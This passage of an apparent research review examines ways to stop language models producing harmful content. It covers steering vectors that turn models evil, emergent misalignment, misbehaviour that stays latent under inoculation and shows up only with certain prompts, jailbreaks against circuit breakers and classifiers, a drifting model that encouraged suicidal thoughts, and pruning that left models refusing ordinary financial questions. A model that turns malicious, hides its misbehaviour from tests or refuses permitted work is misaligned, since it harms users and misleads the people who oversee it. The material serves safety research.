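A more efficient version of preventative steering would not satisfy the commenter who hoped for receive-side models. The method works only if adding the vector makes the model behave about as badly as the examples in the training data. Otherwise, the vector would not lower the loss on the bad examples, and the weights would still have to learn the trait. The method therefore requires a model that a single vector can turn evil, a kind of model that the vector condition forbids. In a related discussion, another participant suggested that the method makes sense when a model already contains the circuitry to turn the vector into bad behaviour.

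The training may even strengthen this circuitry. Fine-tuning trains the model *with the vector added* to predict the bad examples, so anyone who later adds the vector again restores the combination that was trained to produce them. Comparing the vector's effect before and after training would show how serious this is, but Tang and colleagues, like Chen and Arditi, tested their preventatively steered models only with the vector removed.

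Preventative steering still helps keep a model from producing harmful content, but removing its ability to do so requires other methods, such as pruning. Researchers have since tried pruning against emergent misalignment.

### Should anyone store such a vector?

The receive-side remark was a reply to a harsher comment, whose writer called extracting "evil" features one of the most irresponsible things an AI developer could do. The writer argued that a developer who stores the vector may be one line of code away from adding it to a deployed model by mistake, and that a model might escape during training while the vector is active. A responsible developer, in this writer's view, stores no evil vectors at all. The person who replied thought this too harsh for current models but agreed with it for a strongly superintelligent one.

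The harsher comment linked to an older article, *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017), on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. Yudkowsky defines a *hyperexistential risk* as an AI whose results would be worse than quickly killing everyone, and argues that the design of an advanced AI should be far from any design that poses such a risk.

Suppose an AI contains an exact description, V, of everything people value, and acts to maximize V. A single sign error would make it minimize V instead, producing the worst world people could imagine. An extortionist could also use V to find the most effective threat. Yudkowsky considers adding a harmless decoy that the AI would rate as worse than anything else, so that a reversed AI would pursue the decoy. He rejects the simple version because the AI would have a reason to delete the decoy from its successors.

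Yudkowsky prefers to leave the information out. If the people who label examples for the AI give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad", a reversed sign would not single out anything worse than death. This is possible only because the worst outcomes are a small target. He thinks ordinary catastrophes are unavoidably close, since any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it after a simple failure.

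An evil vector resembles the reversed-sign example because a sign error would add the vector instead of subtracting it. But a 7-billion-parameter model that writes like a villain cannot bring about the outcomes Yudkowsky describes, and villainous writing is not a small target in a model trained on the web.

Taken strictly, the principle also counts against a model that understands harmful content but can't produce it. If the model can explain in detail why an act is cruel, it contains information about cruelty. A model with only a single label for everything very bad could detect harm but not explain it.

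### The direction exists whether or not anyone extracts it

One reply to the harsher comment is that deleting the vector from a company's files doesn't delete the direction from the model. The best evidence for this is emergent misalignment, in which ordinary fine-tuning made models malicious without anyone computing a vector. The experiment that Aaronson discussed, by Betley and colleagues (2025), used 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the rate of misaligned answers in that line of work at roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. In an open-weight Qwen model, it was only 4.7%.

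In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health and car maintenance. They then asked 44 other questions and measured misalignment as the percentage of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0%, models trained on insecure code scored about 20%, and models trained on wrong answers about maths, science, health or cars scored 56% to 71%.

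The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. They had trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they assumed that the important features form during pretraining. Of the ten features that most strongly influenced misalignment, the strongest was one they called the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%, with no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, and almost eliminated it in the model fine-tuned on insecure code.

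So a widely used commercial model that scored 0% on this test failed the vector condition badly. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) adds that the steered answers sometimes broke off or made no sense, because a single vector is an imprecise way to steer a model.

The toxic persona feature is also involved in both reading and writing. It is most active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a novel. Adding it makes the model write like a comically evil character. The slang features show the same pattern, which fits the way pretraining rewards reading and writing together.

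Drake and Eberstadt found more evidence that the direction dates from pretraining. They took a misalignment direction from one Qwen model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining and had not been trained to misbehave. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, a small increase over the roughly 1.1% they got by adding random directions.

The direction therefore exists before anyone extracts it, and somebody with the model's parameters could compute it again. The reply still answers part of the harsher comment, because a developer can't accidentally add a vector that nobody has computed. It doesn't answer the receive-side objection that the model contains such a direction, which these experiments confirm.

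Evil behavior also involves more than one direction. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad data weakens some features as well as strengthening others. Strengthening the weakened features made the misaligned models behave well again, but subtracting many of the same features from the original model had little effect. A search for harmful vectors could therefore miss features that help keep a model safe.

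### Removing the direction during fine-tuning

*Concept-ablation fine-tuning* seems to work in the opposite way to preventative steering. It removes the unwanted directions from the activations only during fine-tuning. According to Drake and Eberstadt, its developers reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

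The toy arithmetic shows how both methods can succeed. Preventative steering supplies the trait level of 1 needed to fit the data. Ablation holds the level at 0 whatever the value of w, so changing w doesn't affect the loss, and training leaves w unchanged. The model then has to fit the data in some other way, for example by learning only to write insecure code.

One of the method's developers tested this explanation after readers asked why opposite methods gave similar results. Ablation both changes the activations and blocks learning along the removed direction. In one model, changing the activations without blocking learning worked almost as well as the full method. In the other model, changing the activations alone did not help, but blocking learning alone recovered most of the benefit. The developers do not know why the models differed.

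Pushing a model away from the direction during training is riskier than removing the direction. If the vector supplies −1 and fitting the data requires 1, the weights have to learn 2, and once the vector is gone the trait is stronger than the data alone would have made it. Drake and Eberstadt found something like this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Steering away from the misalignment direction raised the rate of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50% in three separate training runs. Random vectors of the same size did not raise it.

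Yet when Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction while training a larger Qwen model on insecure code, misalignment fell to 2.0% of coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. They suggest that the effect depends on the kind of data. The insecure code doesn't openly signal harm, so the evil character is only a shortcut for learning to write it, and a model can learn to do so another way. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and learning it brings the model close to general misbehaviour anyway.

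Concept ablation leaves the directions from pretraining in place, so, like preventative steering, it doesn't make a model meet the vector condition. It might help with abilities that a model has not yet acquired. A participant in the discussion suggested using preventative steering if the model can already produce the bad behaviour and ablation if it can't, but called this pure speculation.

### Asking for the trait in words

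A developer can also supply the trait with an instruction instead of a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when they used the finished model. The instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour in the data, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character.

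In a harmless demonstration, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. The evil instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three training sets, one of which contained nothing worse than unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code.

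The protection depends on what the instruction means. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code didn't protect the model. In another experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented association worked only after the researchers had taught the model that association. Inoculation prompting thus requires a model to understand the trait and to be able to display it when told to. A model that could understand "evil" but not produce it might not benefit from this protection, although it would also need it less.

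The ability remains after training. Tan and colleagues found that several instructions still brought out broad misbehaviour in the finished models, including "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but left the bad behaviour latent.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues examined this weakness more closely in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Inoculated models behaved well on the usual tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the instruction from training, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs and including written reasoning in the training examples each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it. This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own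 models.

Diluting bad data with good data had a similar result. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions. The rate was 22.3% when the researchers asked for the answers in a format that resembled code.

Training on good examples afterwards can also make a model seem fixed when it isn't. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code from 17.7% to 0.1% with just 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, models could still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of code. The output condition covers every harmful context, and these models fail even in some harmless contexts. A test of that condition should therefore include prompts that resemble the bad examples in the model's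 training data.

### The Assistant axis

A developer can also try to hold a model to a good character rather than suppress a bad one. In work published in January 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators recorded the activations of three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, as they played 275 characters. The direction in the activations that best distinguished the characters ran from consultants and analysts at one end to ghosts and hermits at the other. The *Assistant axis*, the average difference in activations between the models' usual Assistant character and all the others, pointed in nearly the same direction. The researchers found a very similar axis in versions of the models from before post-training.

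When researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant end, the models became more willing to take on other identities, and some invented human life stories. Models also drifted this way on their own during long conversations about a user's emotional distress or the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation, a model that had drifted encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. Models near the far end of the axis were more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though that end is not especially evil. This agrees with OpenAI's finding about weakened assistant features, since in both cases harm comes partly from losing a good character rather than gaining a bad one.

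To prevent drift, the researchers developed *activation capping*, which despite its name sets a minimum. If h is an activation, v the Assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ the minimum, the program replaces h with

h + max(0, τ − h · v) × v

With τ at 2, the program raises an activation that scores −1 along the axis to 2 and leaves one that scores 5 unchanged. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a suitable minimum for τ is the score that a quarter of the recorded activations fall below, which is also about average for the Assistant. Capping several layers at once roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character, without reducing its abilities. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that minimums chosen for English do not transfer to other languages, so τ may need adjusting for each language.

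Capping could also partly protect against steering vectors. If someone added a vector at an earlier layer that pushed the model away from the Assistant, the cap would raise the score along the axis back to the minimum. But it would not counteract a vector at right angles to the axis, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the cap off.

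## 2024 to 2026: disabling harmful generation while keeping recognition

Preventative steering and activation capping leave a model able to write harmful text. Other methods try to damage only that ability in a finished model. An early one, from 2024, scrambles the model's activations when it starts a harmful answer. A study from April 2026 deletes a tiny share of the model's parameters and then checks what the model still understands. It is the most direct test so far of whether recognising harm can be separated from writing it.

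### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained chat models with a two-part loss. Let a be an activation in the original model and b the activation at the same place in the model being trained.

- On harmful answers, the loss is the cosine similarity of a and b, or zero if that is negative.
- On harmless text and on refusals, the loss is the distance between a and b.

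At the start the two models are identical, so the first part is 1 and the second is 0. If a is (3, 4) on a harmful answer and training turns b to (4, −3), their cosine similarity is 0. The later layers then receive input quite unlike what is needed to continue the answer. The second part keeps everything else unchanged. Leaving the refusals out of the second part made the models more resistant to attacks but less capable.

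Automatically optimised jailbreaks succeeded against two ordinary chat models in 88.7% and 44.5% of cases. With circuit breakers, they succeeded in 11.2% and 2.5%. Using a probe to detect harm in the activations instead left success rates of at least 14.6% and 9.1%.

Later tests of circuit breaking were less favourable. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) examined attacks that directly change the numbers a model looks up for each input token, and concluded that the method's robustness to them may have been overestimated. These attacks can change each token differently, which a single fixed vector can't do, so their success doesn't show whether circuit breaking meets the vector condition. In O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 experiments, fine-tuning on Wikipedia was enough to undo circuit breaking.

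### Finding the weights that produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, did not retrain anything. They used *pruning*, which sets individual parameters, or weights, to zero. To choose the weights, they took harmful answers that each model had written with its refusals disabled, and computed the loss

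L = −log p(answer | request)

They then gave each weight w the score

w × (gradient of L with respect to w)

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −2, so its score is −1. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, which raises the loss by about −0.5 × −2 = 1. An increase of 1 in the loss means the harmful answer is about 2.7 times less likely. This is approximate because a gradient describes very small changes. In a real model, most single weights affect the loss far less than this.

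The sign of the score matters. If the gradient were +2, the score would be +1, and deleting the weight would make the harmful answer *more* likely. Pruning methods usually ignore the sign because they are meant to shrink networks, which requires only the size of each weight's effect. Orgad and colleagues prune only weights with strongly negative scores.

Some of those weights also help the model write ordinary text. The researchers scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and excluded the most important ones from pruning. For example, if weights A, B, C and D are the most important for harmful answers, and B and D are also important for harmless ones, only A and C are pruned.

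They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The pruned weights made up about 0.0005% of all parameters, or roughly 40,000 of Llama's 8 billion.

### What the pruned models could no longer write

The researchers tested the models on harmful requests from other collections, using eight kinds of attack. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to responses that both complied and contained specific, relevant information. The table shows average scores before and after pruning for five of the attacks. A dash means the attack did not work on the original model or the model could not read the request.

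| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts in ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Automatically optimised text | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Requests in an encoded form | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Very long jailbreak prompts | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless examples | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

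The scores fell in every case, but not always by much. With long prompts cut to about a sixteenth of their length, the pruned Llama did no better than the original (0.245 against 0.218).

The hardest test combined two attacks, one of which disabled refusal. On requests from the collection used to choose which weights to prune, pruning could lower the scores by 82% to 95% while reducing accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. It worked less well on requests from a separate collection, where Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 there and the larger one scored 0.46, so the larger model had kept much of its ability to produce harmful content.

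Pruned models often broke down in this test. Some repeated a single letter, and others produced garbled fragments of a refusal. In a talk before the paper came out, Orgad (2026) said the models became incoherent only in response to harmful requests, and that she couldn't remove their refusals completely without ruining them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from refusal (a lower g in the earlier formula) rather than from a lost ability to write (a lower h).

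Other abilities declined only slightly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and scores on a set of common-sense and reasoning tests fell by four or five points. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, so the effect depends on which weights are deleted.

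Orgad and colleagues also tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights. They chose weights using only one category of harmful answers, such as malware, and removed any examples that overlapped with the category they would test. Pruning these weights also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and weights chosen using the other categories had similar effects. The weights for different harms overlapped with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions. This is surprising, because writing malware and writing insults seem to need quite different skills. The shared weights presumably don't store the model's knowledge of either.

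### Writing, refusing, explaining and detecting

After damaging the models' ability to write harmful answers, the researchers measured three other abilities. They asked the models to explain why a request was harmful, and had another language model grade the explanations from 1 to 5. They also asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful, using both harmful requests and harmless variants of them. Finally, they counted the models' refusals.

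| Ability | Llama 8B, before → after | Qwen 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Explaining the harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Recognising harmful requests | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Recognising harmless requests | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |

Pruning damaged the models' understanding of harmful content far less than their ability to write it. The paper's description of that understanding as nearly intact is a little generous. After pruning, Llama classified almost a third of the harmless requests as harmful, up from 2% before, and scores for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a point on a five-point scale. Both models could still distinguish most harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the danger reasonably well.

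The pruned models could do this only when the researchers supplied the opening words of their explanations and answers, as they did for the results in the table. When simply asked to explain the harm in a request, both models refused nearly every time, although the original Qwen had refused only 1% of the time. The pruned Qwen also refused to answer 91% of the yes/no questions. A company that runs its own moderation system could supply the opening words too, but a member of the public who asked a pruned assistant about a threatening letter would probably get a refusal.

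The tests also cover only part of what a receive-side model has to understand. When asked for an explanation, the model was told that the request was harmful, so it only had to say why. All the texts were requests addressed to the model, most of them openly harmful. Nobody asked the models about a politely worded threat sent to someone else, or about what its sender might do next, so we don't know whether a pruned model could help the shopkeeper.

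To test whether the abilities can be lost independently, Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights for refusing, explaining and detecting. They borrowed the idea from the study of brain injuries. If a patient can understand speech but not produce it, the two abilities may still share a mechanism, because speaking could be harder and so fail first. A second patient with the opposite problem rules out that explanation. Neurologists call such a pair of cases a *double dissociation*.

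Models that were unable to write harmful answers still refused harmful requests, and models that had lost most of their refusals still wrote harmful answers. This agrees with the 2024 finding that refusal blocks harmful answers without removing the ability to write them.

Pruning could remove harmful writing while keeping explanation, but the reverse didn't clearly work. Pruning the weights for explanation in Llama lowered the explanation score to 1.2, but also made the model mostly incoherent on harmful subjects, so it could no longer write harmful answers either. In Qwen, the explanations got only somewhat worse, and harmful answers increased. Pruning could remove detection from Qwen without much other damage, but in Llama detection disappeared only when the model also lost the ability to answer trivia and write coherently. A developer of a receive-side model doesn't need the reverse to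 work, because the aim is to remove writing and keep understanding. The Llama results suggest that recognising harm depends on much of what the model needs for language in general, which would help explain why recognition survived the loss of so few weights.

Pruning weights to remove refusal unexpectedly impaired Qwen's understanding of harm. The more drastic of two methods deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. After it, Qwen recognised only 18% of harmful requests as harmful and explained harm wrongly, for example by objecting that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. After the gentler method, Qwen still recognised 63%. The damage also depends on whether refusal is removed by pruning at all. Zhao and colleagues had found in 2025 that subtracting the refusal direction, a less crude intervention than deleting weights, usually left a model's judgement of harm unchanged.

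### Where the separation comes from

Not every ability can be removed this way. When the researchers pruned the weights that mattered most for trivia questions, the models lost factual knowledge and the ability to write harmful text at about the same rate. Harmful writing is therefore unusual in relying on weights that the model's other abilities mostly don't need. Pruning those weights leaves dangerous knowledge in place, which agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' view that such knowledge and the tendency to write harmful text are different problems.

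The separation seems to come largely from safety training. Pruning that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five points reduced harmful answers by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama, but by only 47.5% in the version that was only pretrained. The pretrained Qwen models were an exception, with reductions of over 93%, but they already refused many harmful requests, probably because their pretraining data included examples of refusal.

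The developers of OLMo 3 published copies of the model from each stage of training, which made it possible to see when the change occurs. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in the three post-training copies, so that only a real loss of writing ability would count, and allowed pruning to lower trivia accuracy by up to ten points. Pruning reduced harmful answers by 38.5% in the copy whose post-training had included only example conversations, by 94.1% after preference training with DPO, and by 95.6% after the reinforcement learning that followed. Learning to refuse was evidently not enough to produce the change. The researchers do not claim that DPO itself is the cause, since the stages differ in other ways and nobody has tested those differences one at a time.

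This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO barely changed the parameters of GPT-2. But a comparison of whole vectors could easily miss a change that affects a few weights in every million. DPO might also leave most of the mechanism for harmful writing intact while making the model depend on a small part of it, though neither study tested this.

The results also depended on model size. In the Qwen family, the researchers could not separate harmful writing from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but with considerable damage to those other abilities, and the separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. If the trend continues, pruning would work better on the larger models that companies deploy, but the study tested none of those.

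Pruning the weights also affects how models answer harmless questions on subjects close to those they learn to refuse. One such subject is financial advice, where models refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary financial advice questions after pruning, compared with 2.3% before. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen began 73% of its replies with an apology but then usually answered. Standard tests of general ability did not reveal this, because few of their questions are on subjects close to refused ones.

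### Where in the model harmful writing happens

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) argue roughly that models recognise harm in their early layers and write harmful text in their late ones. If so, a developer could change the late layers without changing recognition. They studied six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that differ in a word or two, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one on making a book.

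They ran the harmful prompt while replacing the activations at one layer with those from the harmless prompt, then measured how far the model's prediction of the next token moved towards the harmless case:

effect = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(altered) − P(harmless)|

Each P is the set of probabilities for the next token, and the bars add up the differences over the whole vocabulary. If the two prompts lead to predictions 0.8 apart, and replacing a layer's activations brings them to 0.5 apart, the effect is 0.3. The effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. Within the late layers, the steps that transform each position separately had more influence than the attention steps. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers establish that a prompt is harmful and late layers produce the harmful response.

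The measurements don't support such a specific conclusion. The paired prompts differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so some of the effect may come from the difference between books and bombs in general. The next token is also weak evidence of whether a model can write a complete harmful answer. If the program replaced every activation at a layer, and the paired prompts had equal length, the later layers should compute exactly the harmless prediction, and the effect should be equally large at every layer. The effect varied by layer, so the program probably replaced less than the description implies.

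Orgad and colleagues got a different answer when they pruned their chosen weights in only a limited range of layers. Five to seven neighbouring layers were enough to reproduce the full effect on refusal, but no small range was enough for harmful writing. In Llama, it took 16 of the 32 layers, from the third to the eighteenth, and pruning the weights only in the second half of the model had no effect. In the Qwen models, no range covering half the layers or fewer was enough.

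The two studies measured different things, and most models in the first study were of a size at which Orgad and colleagues found little separation. But the second study tested complete answers, so it is better evidence about where in a model the ability to write them is located. That ability appears to depend on few weights, spread over much of the model, and a developer can't remove it by changing only the last layers.

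### Pruning against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment might also depend on shared weights. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of harm changes weights that the model also uses for other kinds, so the bad behaviour spreads.

They tested this with three sets of 6,000 examples, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on 5,000 examples from one set and had it respond to the remaining 1,000 prompts. They used these responses to choose which weights to prune from the original model, then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted a response as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and unrelated to the subject of the training.

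Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and in most cases it worked about as well when the pruned weights came from a different set. When a user complained about her husband, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned and fine-tuned version suggested couples therapy. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on as thoroughly as the unpruned ones, so pruning only limited how far the behaviour spread beyond that training. In one case, pruning also lowered a model's programming scores.

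Pruning the weights behind harmful answers only occasionally reduced the misalignment that models developed after fine-tuning. "Harmful generation" therefore covers at least two behaviors that a developer would have to remove separately: answering harmful requests and volunteering harmful content when nobody asked.

### Retraining and steering a pruned model

Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers. The researchers expected this because the knowledge was still there. But the recovered answers often had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer without the substance. A separate grader, which judged how much an answer would help someone with bad intentions, rated them lower than answers from unpruned models given the same training. The usual classifier missed some of this difference. When asked for a poem in praise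 of genocide, a pruned and retrained model wrote one condemning it, and the classifier rated this poem as more harmful than the unpruned model's poem of praise.

Orgad and colleagues present pruning as a way to study models, not as a safeguard ready for use. In her talk, Orgad said she was not proposing it as a defence against jailbreaks, although it could be the beginning of one.

None of the eight attacks in the study adds a steering vector, so the vector condition remains untested. A listener at the talk asked whether Orgad had tried steering a pruned model, guessed that it would have no effect because the weights were zero, and then withdrew the question. That guess may be too optimistic, because more than 99.999% of the weights are still in place and a steering vector acts on the residual stream, which they all use.

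Whether a vector could restore the lost ability depends on what the deleted weights contributed. Suppose they added about (2, 1) to an activation whenever the model wrote something harmful. Adding that same vector each time would then replace them. If they added (2, 1) in one context and (−1, 3) in another, no single vector could replace both contributions. The transfer between kinds of harm suggests that the weights contribute something common to all of them, which a vector might supply. But the weights are spread over many layers, which makes it less likely that one vector at one layer would be enough.

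A vector that only removes refusal would probably achieve less in a pruned model than in an ordinary one, because in existing tests, disabling refusal by other means brought back only part of the harmful output. This result may not extend to vectors that add a trait, such as the evil persona vector, particularly since the weights behind harmful answers had so little to do with emergent misalignment. To find out, researchers would have to search for the most effective vector of each size in a pruned model and in its original, and compare how much harmful text the two models then write.

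## 2025 and 2026: how deployed systems divide reading from writing, and what a model that cannot write harm would lose

Companies that run large assistants mostly describe safeguards that, unlike pruning, leave the model able to write harmful text. The companies try to stop that text from reaching users, either by training the model to give safer answers or by adding classifiers that check what it reads and writes. These safeguards target the output condition, since users of such a service can't add vectors.

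### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this went wrong in OpenAI's o3. They used two different wordings to ask for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. The model gave full specifications when the question sounded neutral and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. According to OpenAI's shorter account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the person asking could be preparing a holiday display or building explosives. Questions like this, whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, are called *dual-use*.

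OpenAI introduced a different method, *safe-completion* training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers a reason and some alternatives. It then practises on further requests and receives a reward for each reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering something safe that serves the same purpose. The safety score is lower for more serious violations. The table uses invented scores for a question about how car thieves work.

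| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for stealing a car | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Overview with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a safety score of zero. A bare refusal is safe but scores low overall, so the formula pushes the model toward the most useful reply within the rules.

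The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests on sensitive subjects, and another model graded the replies. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use requests safer. It left safety about the same on harmless and openly malicious requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

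In the controlled comparison, the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and general safety information scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding such information to its refusals. That information helps users with a legitimate need, but the higher score doesn't mean the model did much more of what people had asked.

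The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 requests on illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, and they broadly agreed with the automatic grader. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of replies safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%.

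*Safe-completion* training depends on receive-side understanding. To write a useful overview of car theft, the model has to recognise which details would help a thief and leave them out. A model that can do this could presumably write those details too, and the training only teaches it not to. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether a steering vector would make the model include them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes safe-completion as part of a wider move from bare refusals to explanations and alternatives. It uses steering for a similar purpose, changing the style of refusals while trying to preserve the decision to refuse.

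### Putting recognition in a separate classifier

A company can also leave the decision to a *guard model*, a classifier that reads the request, the reply or both and returns only a verdict. The model that recognises harm then doesn't have to write the replies. The company can train the guard on any amount of abuse without teaching the assistant to produce it, and correct the guard's mistakes without retraining the assistant.

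Anthropic's guards are called *constitutional classifiers* because they learn from artificial examples based on a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. According to Anthropic, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which works in two stages:

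- A linear probe reads Claude's own activations during the whole exchange, including while it writes the reply.
- If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

Like Latent Guard, which read only the request, the probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. A probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

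The researchers had testers attack four versions of the system. The researchers counted it as a serious failure of the system if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
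| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Reading the reply together with the request roughly halved the failure rate. The further improvement in the last row is less certain because it is based on one failure in about 198,000 queries, compared with five in 569,000 for the system above it. The reduction in compute is much clearer.

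In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The flagged queries include harmful ones, so harmless queries flagged by mistake made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The trial doesn't show how many harmful queries the system missed.

The mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier are also more independent than those of two separate classifiers. A second recogniser helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first's, which explains why the combination did better than either part alone.

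Google and OpenAI use activation classifiers too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests to carry out cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error rate, although the margins of error were wide. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions activation classifiers for cyber abuse among the safeguards for GPT-5.6, along with trained refusals and later review of suspicious activity.

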